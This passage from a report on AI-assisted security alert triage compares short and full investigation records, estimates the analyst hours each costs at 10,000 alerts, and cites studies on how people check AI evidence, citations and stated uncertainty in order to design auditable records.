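Most alerts don't need a record this long. The report that CORTEX writes is a useful model for a shorter one. Wei and colleagues limit it to a verdict, a category, a brief reason, and key details such as users and addresses. One category is "Undetermined", for alerts with insufficient evidence. But CORTEX counts these alerts as not needing action, so a lack of evidence can end an investigation. The workflow by Eilertsen and colleagues handles this better, because an "uncertain" verdict can come with a recommendation to investigate further.

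A short form for a routine dismissal might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Dismissed. The rule worked correctly, but the activity was authorised. |
| Decisive evidence | The traffic came from the company's own vulnerability scanner during a scheduled scan (links to the log entry and the scan calendar). |
| Most plausible attack | An intruder is using the scanner. The targets match the scheduled scan exactly, which makes this unlikely. |
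| Empty or failed searches | None |
| Reopen if | The scanner is active outside its schedule. |

The agent should not use this form if a failed query could have changed the verdict. For example, it could not have closed the clerk's ticket this way while the change-ticket query was unanswered.

An analyst should have the full form before locking an account or isolating a machine, because a mistake can interrupt people's work. Isolating the university's web server over an image request would have done this. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) also recommends adapting explanations to the risk of the task. Dismissals that concern critical systems, such as the servers that manage everyone's accounts, justify the full form too.

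The SOC can have analysts fully review a random sample of all other dismissals. The agent needs to save its complete search log for every alert, even when it displays only the short form, so that the reviewers can check it.

### What each form costs at 10,000 alerts

In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, the AI system escalated 219 and dismissed 9,781. The estimate below also assumes that:

- 50 of the 219 escalations propose locking an account or isolating a machine
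- questioning a full form takes 20 minutes
- checking any other escalation takes 10 minutes
- reading a short form takes 30 seconds
- analysts fully review 100 of the dismissals

The 10- and 20-minute figures are loosely based on *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, in which the three analysts who used the companion most had median closing times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket. Those times include interruptions, and the analysts were not using these forms. The other figures are guesses.

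| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full form before a lock or isolation | 50 × 20 minutes | 17 |
| Other escalations | 169 × 10 minutes | 28 |
| Full review of sampled dismissals | 100 × 20 minutes | 33 |
| Total | | 78 |

If the 10,000 alerts arrive in one day, this work would take about ten analysts eight hours each, without breaks. Questioning a full form for every alert would take 3,333 hours, or 417 analysts. Fuchs estimates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 analysts. At that rate, 10,000 alerts would take 208.

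The total is sensitive to the assumptions. If a full form takes 40 minutes, for example, it rises from 78 to 128 hours.

Reading the short forms for the other 9,681 dismissals would add 81 hours and more than double the total. This would probably be a poor use of time, since an analyst can do little in 30 seconds except agree, and wrong dismissals misled many analysts in the Microsoft trial. The short forms are more useful as data that software can search. If someone discovers that the scan calendar was wrong, for instance, a search can find every dismissal that relied on it.

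A random sample of 100 dismissals is too small to find rare missed attacks, but it can show how often the records are unsound. If 5 per cent of dismissals relied on a log that wasn't working, the sample would contain about five. If reviewers found none, the true share would probably be below 3 per cent.

The SOC could also review the dismissals most likely to be wrong. Those with a failed query or an untested assumption are probably a more manageable group than those with an empty search. AIDA dismissed four of the ten attacks whose investigations included an empty search, compared with three of the other 215. However, Tsegai and colleagues report an average of 1.17 empty searches per investigation across all alerts, and most of those alerts were harmless, so reviewing every dismissal with an empty search would take far too long.

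A SOC may find it hard to justify spending 33 hours reviewing closed tickets. According to Crowley, the number of incidents handled has been the most commonly reported SOC metric for ten years in a row, and these reviews do not increase that number.

### Long records go unread, but short ones hide gaps

People seldom open supporting evidence. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that, in a test of several AI chat systems, users hovered over or clicked references less than 25 per cent of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. Users were satisfied with the answers anyway, and often agreed with them without checking a source. An analyst with a long queue may check evidence just as rarely.

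Short records, by contrast, can leave out too much. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by AI often omitted critical details or contained errors. Analysts in the field study also removed information, deleting the companion's stated uncertainty on 26 of the 108 tickets before filing the report. They may have had good reasons, as with the students' tunnels, but a later reader can't tell whether the analyst resolved the doubt or ignored it.

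The summary has to be sound on its own, because analysts in that study tended either to use the companion's draft almost unchanged or to write their own. On 59 of the 108 tickets, the final report kept at least 95 per cent of the draft.

A layered record can address both objections. The analyst first sees one screen, like the first table of the specimen, that shows the decisive log entry next to the conclusion. Each claim links to its query and results, and the full search log and version details are one level further down. Software should fill in the "open gap" line from the status of each query, so that the model cannot leave out a failure. If an analyst closes the ticket with a gap still listed, the form should prompt the analyst to record what resolved it.

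Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design for website data in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. When a user hovers over a figure in the chatbot's answer, a panel shows the filters and calculations behind it. In an experiment, 90 people rated the accuracy of claims that were all correct. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the claims 2.55 with the panel, 2.44 with computer code, and 0.93 with no explanation.

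That result shows only that the panel increased trust. In a second experiment with 90 other people, four of the ten claims were wrong, and people rated the wrong claims as less accurate with the panel than with code or no explanation. But the panel highlighted the errors in red, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have found them without the highlighting. Two of the wrong claims came from analyses that had left out a filter. One gave a figure for people of all ages as if it were for those aged 45 to 70. An analyst who can see a query's filters has a chance to notice that kind of mistake.

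There is also some evidence for stating doubts prominently. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group saw how uncertain the AI was about its answer as a whole. This group reported searching the internet in 51 per cent of cases when the AI was wrong and 40 per cent when it was right. People who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens, or not at all, did not check significantly more often when the AI was wrong. For a security record, this favours one plain statement of doubt beside the conclusion over highlighting uncertain words throughout the text.

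A fixed layout can also limit how an analyst checks the record. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that uses cards to pair claims in AI answers about research papers with their evidence. It reports that the rigid cards restricted how people checked the answers. Each query in an investigation record should therefore open in the SIEM, where the analyst can change the dates or the account and run it again.
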